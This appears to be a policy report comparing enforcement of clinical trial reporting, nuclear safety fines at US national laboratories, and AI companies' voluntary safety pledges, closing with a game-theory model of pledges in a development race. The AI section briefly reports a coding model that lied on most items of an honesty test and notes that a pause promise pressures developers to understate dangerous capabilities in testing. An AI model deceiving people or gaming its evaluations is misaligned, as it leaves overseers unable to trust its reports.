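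Companies have also been more willing than non-industry sponsors to commit voluntarily to disclosure. *Commitments by the biopharmaceutical industry to clinical trial transparency* found disclosure policies on the websites of 26 of the 50 largest drug companies, all members of one or both of the two main trade associations. Of ten non-industry sponsors that the researchers also checked, one had made a commitment. Ten is a very small sample, and a published policy doesn't show that a sponsor discloses its results. Still, universities' weaker record under the law doesn't seem to come from a preference for voluntary standards.

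### How NIH treated grantees who did not report

The inspector general's audit is the best evidence on the funding condition. The auditors examined all 72 trials with results due under NIH policy in 2019 or 2020. NIH's own scientists ran half of them, and outside grantees, such as universities and hospitals, ran the other half.

| | NIH's own scientists | Outside grantees |
|---|---|---|
| Trials due | 36 | 36 |
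| Reported on time | 20 (56%) | 15 (42%) |
| Reported late | 11 (31%) | 1 (3%) |
| Not reported when the auditors checked | 5 (14%) | 20 (56%) |
| Late or missing trials that drew a notice from NIH | 15 of 16 | 1 of 21 |

The difference in on-time reporting is only five trials, which could easily be chance in groups this small. The difference in whether results were reported at all is too large to dismiss as chance. NIH sent its own scientists a reminder about six months before the deadline and again every other month, and it nearly always sent a notice if they missed the deadline. It sent grantees no reminders, and it sent a notice to only one of the 21 in breach. That grantee then reported, 299 days late, and was the only one of the 21 that had reported by the time of the check.

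The notices may not account for all of the improvement. NIH employs its own scientists and can put pressure on them in other ways. When the auditors checked again in February 2022, sponsors had also submitted results for 14 of the 25 missing trials. The audit had been running for over a year by then and may well have prompted some of these submissions.

NIH made little use of its power to restrict funding. Ten of the 21 grantees in breach began a new NIH-funded trial before reporting the old one, as did 11 of the 16 in breach within NIH itself. An official in NIH's grants oversight office told the auditors that it did not restrict funding because that would stop funding to the entire institution. NIH preferred to work with university staff until the results were reported.

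This is a good reason not to punish a university for one professor's missing data, but it also means the penalty deterred hardly anyone. In the inequality used earlier, S was enormous and p was close to zero. NIH's penalty was not credible, meaning that people did not believe NIH was willing to impose it.

NIH has since tried smaller penalties on its own staff. Under a January 2022 policy, a scientist who fails to report may get a bad mark in an annual performance review or lose approval for future trials, and in serious cases may be dismissed. NIH told the HHS Office of Inspector General that all of its scientists with results due had since reported, and that those who received a notice had reported within 30 days. This is weak evidence, because it is NIH's own account and covers only a few months. Still, a reprimand is easier to impose than a freeze on a university's grants.

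NIH promised that its computer system would automatically compare each grantee's annual progress report with ClinicalTrials.gov, and that NIH would withhold the next award until the grantee had fixed any breach. The penalty would apply to one project's next payment, which NIH should find easier to withhold.

### The fines that the FDA never collected

The FDA has been even more lenient with fines. It first sends a private warning called a Pre-Notice. If the sponsor doesn't comply, the FDA may issue a public Notice of Noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to correct the breach or risk a fine. According to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, the agency sent 232 Pre-Notices between 2013 and April 2026, and has issued eight Notices of Noncompliance since 2021. DeVito and colleagues had already counted 2,487 breaches by September 2019.

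FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists notices to five companies, two individual doctors and a foundation. It lists no fines, and nobody has yet paid one under the Act. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting* (Russo, 2026) reports two more letters, which the FDA sent to the companies Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026.

The fines would matter if the FDA imposed them. At the 2019 maximum, a year's delay would cost a sponsor about $4.4 million, so even a 1% chance of paying it would make p·S $44,000, which might well exceed the cost of the staff time needed to post one trial. In practice, p has been zero. The procedure also reduces S, because a sponsor that waits for a formal notice and then reports within 30 days will probably pay nothing. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion by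 September 2019, and the tracking website that DeVito helps run now lists a figure above $120 billion.

One obstacle is that the FDA has to study each trial's files to establish whether the Act covers it. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results* (2026) blames this on how the law was drafted. The FDA's analysis found that 29.6% of the trials the Act probably covers had no reported results, whereas an independent tracker put the figure at 21.5%. The FDA was also reluctant to enforce the law. In 2018 one of its analysts wrote to DeVito's team that the agency's goal was "to achieve voluntary compliance with the law". For most sponsors, the legal mandate has therefore worked much like a voluntary pledge, except that outsiders can see who hasn't complied.

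On 30 March 2026 the FDA emailed reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. There is some reason to expect this to work. Sensible Medicine's commentary *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem* recounts that reporting rates rose substantially after Europe's drug regulator sent similar emails, although it had no power to enforce reporting. DeVito welcomed the FDA's reminders but worried that they would be a one-off.

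American reporting had already improved without fines. In September 2019, 36% of trials due to report results had not done so, compared with 21.5% in the tracker's more recent figures. Part of that fall is because sponsors have had longer to report old trials, but the rest is hard to attribute to fear of a fine, since the FDA has never imposed one.

### Why companies report more often

Fear of official penalties can't easily explain the gap between companies and universities. Both risk the same fine, and universities with NIH money could also lose grants, yet universities report less. Companies may take the threat more seriously, perhaps because their lawyers do, but none of these studies measured what sponsors believed. They didn't measure exposure to lawsuits either, so the effect of damages (D) is unknown. Companies also have a stronger motive to break the rule. Bruckner points out that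 a listed company can have good commercial reasons to hide a bad result, whereas academics more often fail to report because an unsuccessful trial does little for their careers.

A more promising explanation is that companies need the FDA to approve their products. A firm with a drug under review has a clear reason not to annoy the FDA, while most university researchers never apply for approval. This would also explain why companies' overdue trials tend to stay unreported, since a firm that has abandoned a drug or run out of money no longer needs the FDA's goodwill for that product.

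The natural test would be to compare trials that support an application to the FDA with similar trials that don't, but outsiders can't do this because ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't disclose whether a trial is part of a new drug application. DeVito and colleagues found that university and government trials with a company partner were somewhat more likely to report on time, but the effect was no longer significant when they restricted the analysis to trials that began under the new rule. A partner can also bring experienced staff as well as an interest in approval.

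The clearest result is that sponsors with more registered trials were more likely to report on time. DeVito and colleagues divided the trials into quarters by how many trials the sponsor had registered. The odds of on-time reporting were almost 12 times as high in the top quarter as in the bottom one, a much larger difference than the one associated with being a company. European Pharmaceutical Review's *Less than half of US clinical trials comply with reporting regulations* gives an on-time reporting rate of 21% for the least experienced sponsors.

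Size doesn't fully explain the companies' lead, because the analysis included both factors at once and a university with many trials still tended to do worse than a company with a similar number. The adjustment is rough, though, since each quarter covers a wide range of trial counts, and the largest drug companies could be much more experienced than the universities grouped with them.

Size may matter mainly because large sponsors have people whose job is to report. Tidmarsh suggests this, noting that big companies usually have regulatory affairs departments. Researchers told the auditors that ClinicalTrials.gov was hard to use, that it required a different format from their proposals, and that adding new data could overwrite the old. A professor who finishes a trial every few years may have to relearn the system each time, while a department has to learn it only once. In 2018, a survey found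 that only 35% of academic organisations had a policy on reporting results.

But no study here compared the number of reporting staff with compliance, so the data can't separate the effect of dedicated staff from that of experience. Money can't be the whole explanation either, because the US government had the worst rate of any type of sponsor. Resources help only if somebody assigns them to the task, and in a university, the professor and the administration may each think that posting the results is the other's job.

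The companies' advantage may also be limited to duties like reporting. A central office can post trial results without changing how doctors treat participants, but laboratory precautions depend on the scientists doing the work. Good reporting is therefore weak evidence of safe conduct. For AI, it is a better guide to whether a developer will publish a safety framework than to whether its engineers will follow it.

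## Nuclear safety fines at US national laboratories

Nuclear safety rules govern how people handle dangerous material, unlike the duty to post trial results. At the US national laboratories, for example, they limit workers' radiation exposure and set procedures to prevent plutonium from starting an uncontrolled chain reaction. From 1996 the US Department of Energy fined contractors that broke these rules, but it could not collect from certain universities and non-profits until Congress changed the law in 2005. The same rules applied to all contractors, so the exemption provides close to a direct test of the effect of fines.

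### Who runs the laboratories and who pays

The department hires contractors to run its laboratories. In the late 1990s the company Lockheed Martin ran Sandia in New Mexico, and the University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design nuclear weapons. The department reimburses a contractor's allowable costs and usually pays a fee on top, which for a company is its profit. GAO's *DOE's Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program Should Be Strengthened* (1999) reports that the University of California would receive about $1.1 billion to run Livermore in fiscal year 1999, plus a fee of up to $6.4 million. Among the contractors GAO listed, companies could earn fees of about 4% of their budgets and non-profits about 0.8%.

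Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the department also indemnifies its contractors for nuclear accidents, meaning that it pays the damages they would otherwise owe. The Department of Energy's 1999 *Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act* gives a limit of $9.43 billion per accident. The indemnity also covers subcontractors and suppliers. A 2024 amendment noted in the U.S. Code moved the end date of the indemnity provisions from 2025 to 2065.

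This makes damages (D) in the earlier inequality close to zero for both companies and universities, at least for nuclear accidents. Fear of lawsuits therefore can't explain much of any difference between them.

### The exemption of 1988

In the 1980s Congress considered withdrawing the cover from contractors that caused an accident through gross negligence or wilful misconduct. According to the Department of Energy, these proposals raised doubts about whether contractors would still take the work and whether victims would receive prompt compensation. The Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988 kept the cover and instead let the department fine contractors up to $100,000 per violation per day.

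The Act exempted seven named contractors from the fines, including the University of California, the University of Chicago and Princeton. The department later exempted all other non-profit educational institutions by rule. GAO says the contractors were exempted mainly because they received no fee at the time. A university would have had to pay a fine out of its own assets, and Congress worried that universities would stop running laboratories rather than take that risk.

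The exemption covered some companies and excluded at least one non-profit. One of the seven exempt contractors was the telephone company AT&T, which ran Sandia for no fee. The seven contractors' subcontractors were also exempt, even if they were companies. Brookhaven Science Associates, a non-profit that took over Brookhaven National Laboratory in 1998, had to pay fines because the Act did not name it and it was not an educational institution.

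The department investigated exempt contractors, calculated their penalties as it did for everyone else, published the results and required them to correct the problem, but it didn't collect the fines. Comparing exempt and non-exempt contractors therefore tests the effect of paying a fine separately from the effects of investigation and bad publicity.

### Violations with and without fines

The department took 33 enforcement actions between 1996 and 1998. The table groups the actions on GAO's list by whether the contractor was exempt, and includes subcontractors in the group whose rules applied to them.

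| | Exempt contractors | Other contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement actions | 7 | 26 |
| Penalties assessed | $605,625 | $1,224,375 |
| Average per action | about $86,500 | about $47,100 |
| Actions with penalties above $100,000 | 4 | 5 |
| Actions with violations in the most serious class | 1 | 1 |

Exempt contractors accounted for 21% of the actions and 33% of the penalties. Non-profits ran laboratories with about 35% of the total budget in 1999, so the exempt contractors don't seem to have broken the rules unusually often, but their violations were more serious on average. But budgets are a poor measure of danger. Several of the non-profit laboratories mainly did physics research, while companies ran Hanford and Savannah River, where old reactors had made material for nuclear weapons. If the exempt contractors' work was less dangerous overall, receiving a third of the penalties is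 a bad record.

Their share was much the same two years later. *Views on Proposed Legislation on Civil Penalties for Nuclear Safety Violations* (Jones, 2001), GAO's testimony to Congress, reports that exempt contractors had received 13 of 57 actions by February 2001 and $1.8 million of the $5.5 million in penalties. The University of California accounted for about three quarters of that $1.8 million. The largest penalty, $605,000, was for an accident at Los Alamos that exposed eight workers to airborne plutonium, five of whom took in detectable amounts. Without that case, the exempt contractors' share of the penalties would fall from 33% to about 24%, so these totals depend heavily on a few accidents.

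Sandia and Los Alamos are the most natural pair to compare because both are weapons laboratories in New Mexico and both had budgets above $1 billion. Each had received four enforcement actions by February 2001. The penalties came to $61,250 at Sandia, which Lockheed Martin had to pay, and $937,500 at Los Alamos, which the university did not have to pay. Los Alamos handles far more plutonium, however, so a similar lapse there is likely to be more dangerous, which weakens the comparison as evidence that fines work.

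Contractors that paid fines also repeated their mistakes. In February 1997 the department fined Lockheed Martin $25,000 because poor controls at its Idaho laboratory had exposed five workers to radiation. Sixteen months later it fined the company another $125,000, citing a "continuing trend" of failures to follow radiation controls there. EHS Today's *Contractor Cited for Failing to Correct Nuclear Safety Violations* reports that Kaiser-Hill, which had bought 69 defective nuclear waste containers, paid $82,500 in 1999 and then $55,000 more because it had not adequately made the corrections it promised.

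These figures cover only violations that the department knew about, and it relied mainly on contractors to report their own. In 1999, according to the Department of Energy, contractors and others reported 229 possible breaches, which led to ten notices of violation and seven fines. Contractors that had to pay fines had more reason not to report violations, which would make exempt contractors look worse than they were. But the department also reduced penalties for prompt reporting, which gave contractors a financial reason to report that exempt contractors lacked. The exemption was in place when the programme began, so there is no earlier record to show whether the fined contractors improved. The figures are consistent with fines having a modest effect or none.

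### Reasons for keeping the exemption

In 1999 the department told Congress that fines had proved "a valuable tool" for making contractors more accountable, but recommended extending the exemption to all non-profits. GAO disagreed and recommended that Congress abolish the exemption.

The department's main argument was that universities would not risk their endowments. If they had to pay fines, they would probably demand higher fees to compensate, which would take money from research "without creating a real financial incentive for safety". GAO replied that nearly all non-profit contractors could by then earn a fee and use it to pay fines, and that the Secretary of Energy could keep each fine below that fee. This addresses the risk to endowments, but not the concern that the government would end up paying the fines through higher fees.

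The department also argued that it could discipline non-profits better through their contracts, by cutting the fee, stopping work or replacing the contractor. These are the penalties of a funding-linked mandate, and like NIH's power to withhold grants, they were much weaker in practice than on paper. In fiscal year 1998 the University of California received 96% of its available fee at Livermore despite $313,125 in assessed penalties. In one of the penalized cases, workers at a shredding facility had received more radiation than the limits allowed. The following year's agreement capped deductions for poor safety and health performance at $252,000, less than the penalties the department had just waived.

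The department used its strongest sanction at Brookhaven, ending its contract with Associated Universities, the non-profit that ran the laboratory. It did so after tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, leaked from a fuel storage basin into the aquifer that supplied nearby residents with drinking water. Until then, the department had consistently rated the contractor's safety and health performance as good or excellent. Termination may deter contractors who think it possible, but years of good ratings would have led Associated Universities to believe its contract was safe.

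Finally, the department argued that exempting non-profits was consistent with their treatment by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear sites. The commission set lower fines for non-profits but still collected them. In 1985 it fined Princeton $2,000 after an employee received too much radiation.

### Small fines and public money

The fines were small compared with the contracts. The $313,125 fine that the University of California did not have to pay for Livermore was about 0.03% of the laboratory's annual budget, though nearly 5% of the available fee. Fluor Daniel, which ran Hanford, had to pay $140,625 in 1998 for violations, some of them connected with an explosion at a plutonium plant. The fee it could earn there the following year was $45.8 million, over 300 times as much. The test therefore compares no fine with a very small one, and provides little evidence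 about the effect of a large fine. A fine of the same size would also have taken a larger share of a university's fee than of a company's.

The department generally reimburses what a contractor spends on safety, but following the rules also takes time, and a contractor earns part of its fee by meeting other goals. A contractor that stops an experiment to fix a monitor may lose more by missing a deadline than it saves by avoiding a fine, so a small fine may not be enough to make it comply.

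Federal taxpayers can also end up paying the penalty itself. The University of California paid the state of California more than $88,000 for breaches of hazardous waste law at Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley between 1989 and 1993. The Department of Energy then reimbursed the university, as their contract required.

Contractors can also recover or protect the money indirectly. A separate 1999 law introduced fines for information security breaches and did not exempt non-profits. According to Jones, the University of California and the department then moved part of the university's fee from the performance-based portion to the guaranteed portion, because they expected the university to face such fines. This change weakened the university's existing financial incentive to perform well.

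Some of the cost does stay with the contractor. In its *Notice of Intent to Investigate Lawrence Livermore National Security* (2025), the Department of Energy told Livermore's current operator to keep separate accounts of what it spends responding to the investigation, because federal law restricts reimbursement of those costs. An investigation can therefore cost a contractor money even if it doesn't lead to a fine.

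### Repeal and the cap on fines

In 1999, GAO urged the department to act without waiting for Congress and drop the part of the exemption that the department itself had created by rule. The department left the matter to Congress, and GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented.

By 2001, however, the department and several contractors had changed their minds. The House Committee on Science's *H.R. 723* (2002) records a hearing on a bill to end the exemption while capping the fines. Eric Fygi, the department's acting general counsel, supported fines up to the amount of a contractor's fee, and said that none of the penalties calculated for non-profits in the previous five years had come close to that amount. Robert Van Ness of the University of California also supported the bill, provided that it protected the university's endowment. He said any contractor that broke safety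 rules and appeared unaccountable would find it difficult to keep the public's trust. The university was willing to accept a small penalty partly to protect its reputation.

That bill did not become law, but the Energy Policy Act of 2005 made a similar change. It removed both the named exemptions and the provision for automatic waivers, according to notes in the U.S. Code. The Code's *Title 42 The Public Health and Welfare* caps total fines for non-profits, but not for companies, at the fees paid under the contract within a one-year period.

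The cap protects some contractors much more than others. With the fees available in 1999, the University of California could have paid up to $8 million a year for violations at Los Alamos, but Princeton would have paid at most $10,000 at its plasma physics laboratory. Stanford, which chose to take no fee for running its particle accelerator, would have paid nothing.

Congress also applied the change only to contracts signed on or after 8 August 2005. The regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, still exempts the named contractors from fines for violations under older contracts. The threat of a fine therefore came later for laboratories with years left on their contracts.

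### Los Alamos after 2006

In 2006 a consortium that included the University of California, the engineering firm Bechtel and other companies took over Los Alamos. Because companies shared in its earnings, the consortium didn't qualify for the non-profit cap on fines. Los Alamos had gone from being run by a university that was completely exempt from fines to being run by a consortium that had a profit motive and faced unlimited fines. If either unlimited fines or a profit motive were enough to produce good compliance, the laboratory's record should have improved markedly.

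Serious safety problems continued. In 2013 the laboratory's director paused most work at the plutonium facility because of weaknesses in the controls meant to prevent an uncontrolled chain reaction, and some of that work did not resume for more than three years. The facility makes and tests plutonium parts for nuclear weapons, so the pause was far more disruptive than a fine of a few hundred thousand dollars.

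This is strong evidence that exposure to fines does not reliably make a commercial operator follow the rules, but weaker evidence that fines have no effect. The consortium inherited the university's buildings and much of its staff, and nobody knows how Los Alamos would have done under the old arrangement. The pause may also reflect better detection or managers who were more willing to stop work. Still, bringing in a new contractor that could be fined did not quickly fix a problem whose solution depended on trained people and careful daily work.

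Los Alamos returned to a non-profit operator, Triad National Security, in 2018, and the Department of Energy continues to find problems there. The department's *Enforcement Letter, Triad National Security, LLC* (2026), dated 29 July, criticises how Triad chose which sealed radioactive sources to exclude when classifying a building's hazard level. An enforcement letter is a warning and carries no fine. The department's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Triad National Security, LLC* (2026) announces an investigation, opened on 20 August under its general worker safety rules, into an electrical injury at the laboratory.

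The Livermore investigation concerns two workers who entered a high radiation area without authorisation in July 2025. The Department of Energy opened it five months later, but a penalty can take much longer. The department's *Final Notice of Violation, Mid-America Conversion Services, LLC* (2026), issued in January to a contractor at its Portsmouth and Paducah sites, concerns deficiencies between 2019 and 2022, so the final decision came at least three years after the deficiencies.

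## AI companies and their voluntary safety pledges

The Department of Energy's fines were small, but the AI pledges of 2023 and 2024 carried none. Companies made these pledges publicly to governments, which sent no inspectors to check compliance. Most of the evidence on whether companies kept them comes from academics and campaign groups, who compared the pledges with what the companies later published. Nearly all of this evidence is about companies, so it can't show whether public laboratories would have kept the same promises better.

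### The White House commitments of 2023

The companies that signed the White House commitments promised eight things. They would red-team their models, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do, research the risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as climate change and cancer.

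Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from these promises, for a total of 480 scores. Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the scores (75.6%), which isn't very high given that two people guessing would agree about half the time. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. The whole team then settled the disputed scores.

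On average, the companies met 53.3% of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, with 25 of the 30 (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%) and Google (76.7%). Apple met the fewest (13.3%). Scores varied just as widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
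| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

One indicator comes from a promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. The researchers awarded the point only if a company document named such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection got the point, for documents that described safety assessments before launch and teams with the power to block malicious users. Adobe had written about an AI ethics engineering team it had set up four years earlier, but it scored zero because the researchers found no clear evidence that the team had any power.

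Adobe and Apple may have received zeros only because they published nothing about their compliance. The companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, and may have kept the other seven without saying so.

The public reporting scores are therefore the fairest test, because the companies had promised to publish this information. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps market them. Only five published the results of safety evaluations, and only five published the results of attacks on their own models. Not every score of zero is a breach, however, because the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any available at the time, including GPT-4. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, and a flagship less powerful than the leading models of 2023 arguably fell outside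 the promise.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. The study gives the average as 17% in the summary but 22.9% in the results, because Palantir, a data analysis company, has full marks in the tables of scores but zero in the text. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies showed no evidence of any of the three protections: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could reach the weights. Companies have good reason to protect files that are so expensive to produce, so many of them probably do more than they publish. But security concerns don't justify publishing nothing, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each documented two of the three protections.

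High scores can also mislead. Half the companies made no audio or image models, so the researchers automatically gave them all four points for marking AI-generated content. Four points out of 30 is 13.3%, the same as Apple's total, so a company could have matched Apple just by not making such models. The researchers also gave credit for useful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

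The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of advanced AI. They averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Membership itself earned some points, because the forum counted as a channel for sharing information about risks, but this affected only two indicators and accounts for 6.7 points of the gap of almost 34 points. The members are also large developers with staff to write policies and reports, like the experienced sponsors who did better at posting trial results. The commitments also suited their business, since a promise to protect model weights means little to a company that mostly uses other developers' models. The study can't separate the effect of having staff from the effect of a promise that fits the business.

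### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Some promises are easier to check because the recipient knows whether they have been kept. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet provided this access in late April 2024. This was a poor start, although some of them may have had no new model to hand over.

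At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the following summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk became intolerable. According to the law firm Freshfields, each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later.

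The French summit opened on 10 February 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early version includes frameworks from 11 of the 20 signatories. One of the 11, from xAI, was only a draft, so at most half of the signatories met the deadline with a finished framework. xAI published its final version that August, six months late. NVIDIA, which was missing from the early list, had published a framework by December. IBM only summarised its existing practices, Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and six others had published nothing.

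Publishing a document was only part of the promise. The Midas Project (2025) reviewed the original 16 signatories just after the deadline and found that ten had not fully kept it. Meta was one of the ten, although it had published a framework. The group gave six organisations an F and none higher than a B-.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the 12 frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 stated conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting its development. The Seoul promise covered both, but only six frameworks did: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. So six of the 20 signatories had put the central promise in writing a year and a half after the summit.

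Stelling and colleagues graded the same 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, which draw on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so better frameworks were possible. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

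These percentages measure how much a company promised, not whether it complied, so a firm that promised little and kept its word would score badly. Several of the researchers' choices also affected the ranking. Reading only the frameworks put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%). The rating site AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, the group behind the study, had also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score.

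### The Future of Life Institute's grades

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from company publications, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the nine answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

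Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The table below lists these grades alongside the scores from Wang and colleagues and from Stelling and colleagues. It includes companies that appear in at least two of the three assessments, as well as those that both signed at Seoul and failed the index.

| Company | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Framework score, 2025 | Index grade, July 2026 |
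|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 76.7% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 18% | not graded |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | D+ |
| NVIDIA | 50.0% | 16% | not graded |
| Cohere | 43.3% | 8% | not graded |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | did not sign | none published | F |

The three assessments roughly agree on which companies do best, but they aren't independent. They are based on many of the same documents, and the index takes its criteria for frameworks from SaferAI. All three favour companies that write a lot about safety.

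The Future of Life Institute, which produces the index, campaigns for tighter regulation of AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the graders share its worries about advanced systems. Some indicators reflect those views. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and another records whether it answered the institute's own survey. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies like itself, which release their model weights so that customers can add their own safety controls. The graders had no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much these factors affected the results.

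The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn promises to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger threshold. This finding doesn't depend much on the graders' opinions, because it concerns changes in published texts.

### Promises that changed

xAI's framework changed between draft and final version. The draft of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and the final framework of August no longer contained them. xAI had never formally adopted the draft, so this wasn't a breach, but it would have been one if the draft had been final.

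The final version did include one clear rule, which barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It later released another model that lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

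Google kept its rule but interpreted it narrowly. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance. In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that that model's existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, but outsiders can't check this. OpenAI called its own framework "ambiguous" when the Midas Project accused it of skipping required safeguards for a coding model, in the dispute that also involved the alleged breach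 of California's law.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind, committed the company to pause if a model became dangerous before the right safeguards were ready, until version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

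Gallagher quotes two people at Anthropic on why it dropped the promise. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, for whom Hadshar had written her report on standards, helped to design the original policy. He said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A positive test result would have forced a slowdown, so the promise gave the company a reason not to test honestly. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic gave in to this pressure. A company's own account of why it dropped a restrictive promise deserves some suspicion, but the problem he describes is real, and it affects any rule that lets a developer run the test that could stop its own work.

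Before the change, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had argued in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for training runs wouldn't tolerate promises that reduce their returns.

Anthropic had also separated its detailed promises from its legal duties. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, it published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. The policy remained voluntary, so Anthropic could drop the pause without changing the framework that the state enforces.

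A company that openly announces it will no longer pause at least tells the public what to expect, and early rules for a new technology are bound to need correction. Stelling and colleagues accept this, but point out that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a retreat. Anthropic did give reasons, but they were mainly about competition, and the models had not become less dangerous.

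### A model of pledges in a race

Kaplan argues that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) use game theory to examine when pledges could solve this problem.

In their model, two developers race for a prize, B, which goes to the first to complete W steps of development. At each step, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost c, or skips them. Skipping them makes a developer s times as fast (s > 1), but if it wins, it has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained. Both developers also earn a little along the way, though in a short race the prize matters far more than these earnings or the cost c.

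Suppose that skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but carries a 50% risk of disaster, and that the prize is worth 100 over the time a safe race takes. If both developers are safe, they share the prize and get 50 each. If only one skips precautions, it wins the whole prize in two thirds of the time, which is worth 150 over the same period, and the risk of disaster reduces this to an expected 75. The safe developer gets nothing. If both skip precautions, each can expect 37.5. Both developers would do better if they were both safe than if neither was, but each does better by skipping precautions, whatever the other does.

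Two formulas mark the limits of this dilemma. A pair of safe developers does better than a pair of unsafe ones if

p > 1 − 1/s

In the model, developers copy whichever strategy earns more. Safety spreads by itself only if it earns more on average against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Leaving out the small terms, that means ½ + 0 > s(1 − p)(1 + ½), or

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

When s is 1.5, the two limits are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers take precautions out of self-interest. Below 33%, the pair as a whole gains from skipping precautions, so a rule that punished everyone who skipped them would reduce their combined gains, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Between the limits, developers need an outside reason to take precautions.

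Before the race, each of the two developers may offer to sign a safety pledge, which binds them only if both do. A developer that signs and then skips precautions loses speed as a penalty. Either the other developer imposes the penalty, and also loses some speed, or an institution such as the European Union does. Developers that refuse to sign face no penalty.

With an effective penalty, the results are good at every level of risk. When the risk is low, developers refuse to sign the pledge and race openly. At the lower risks within the dilemma, the most successful strategy is to sign the pledge, keep it and punish partners who break it. At higher risks, developers that take precautions without signing do best.

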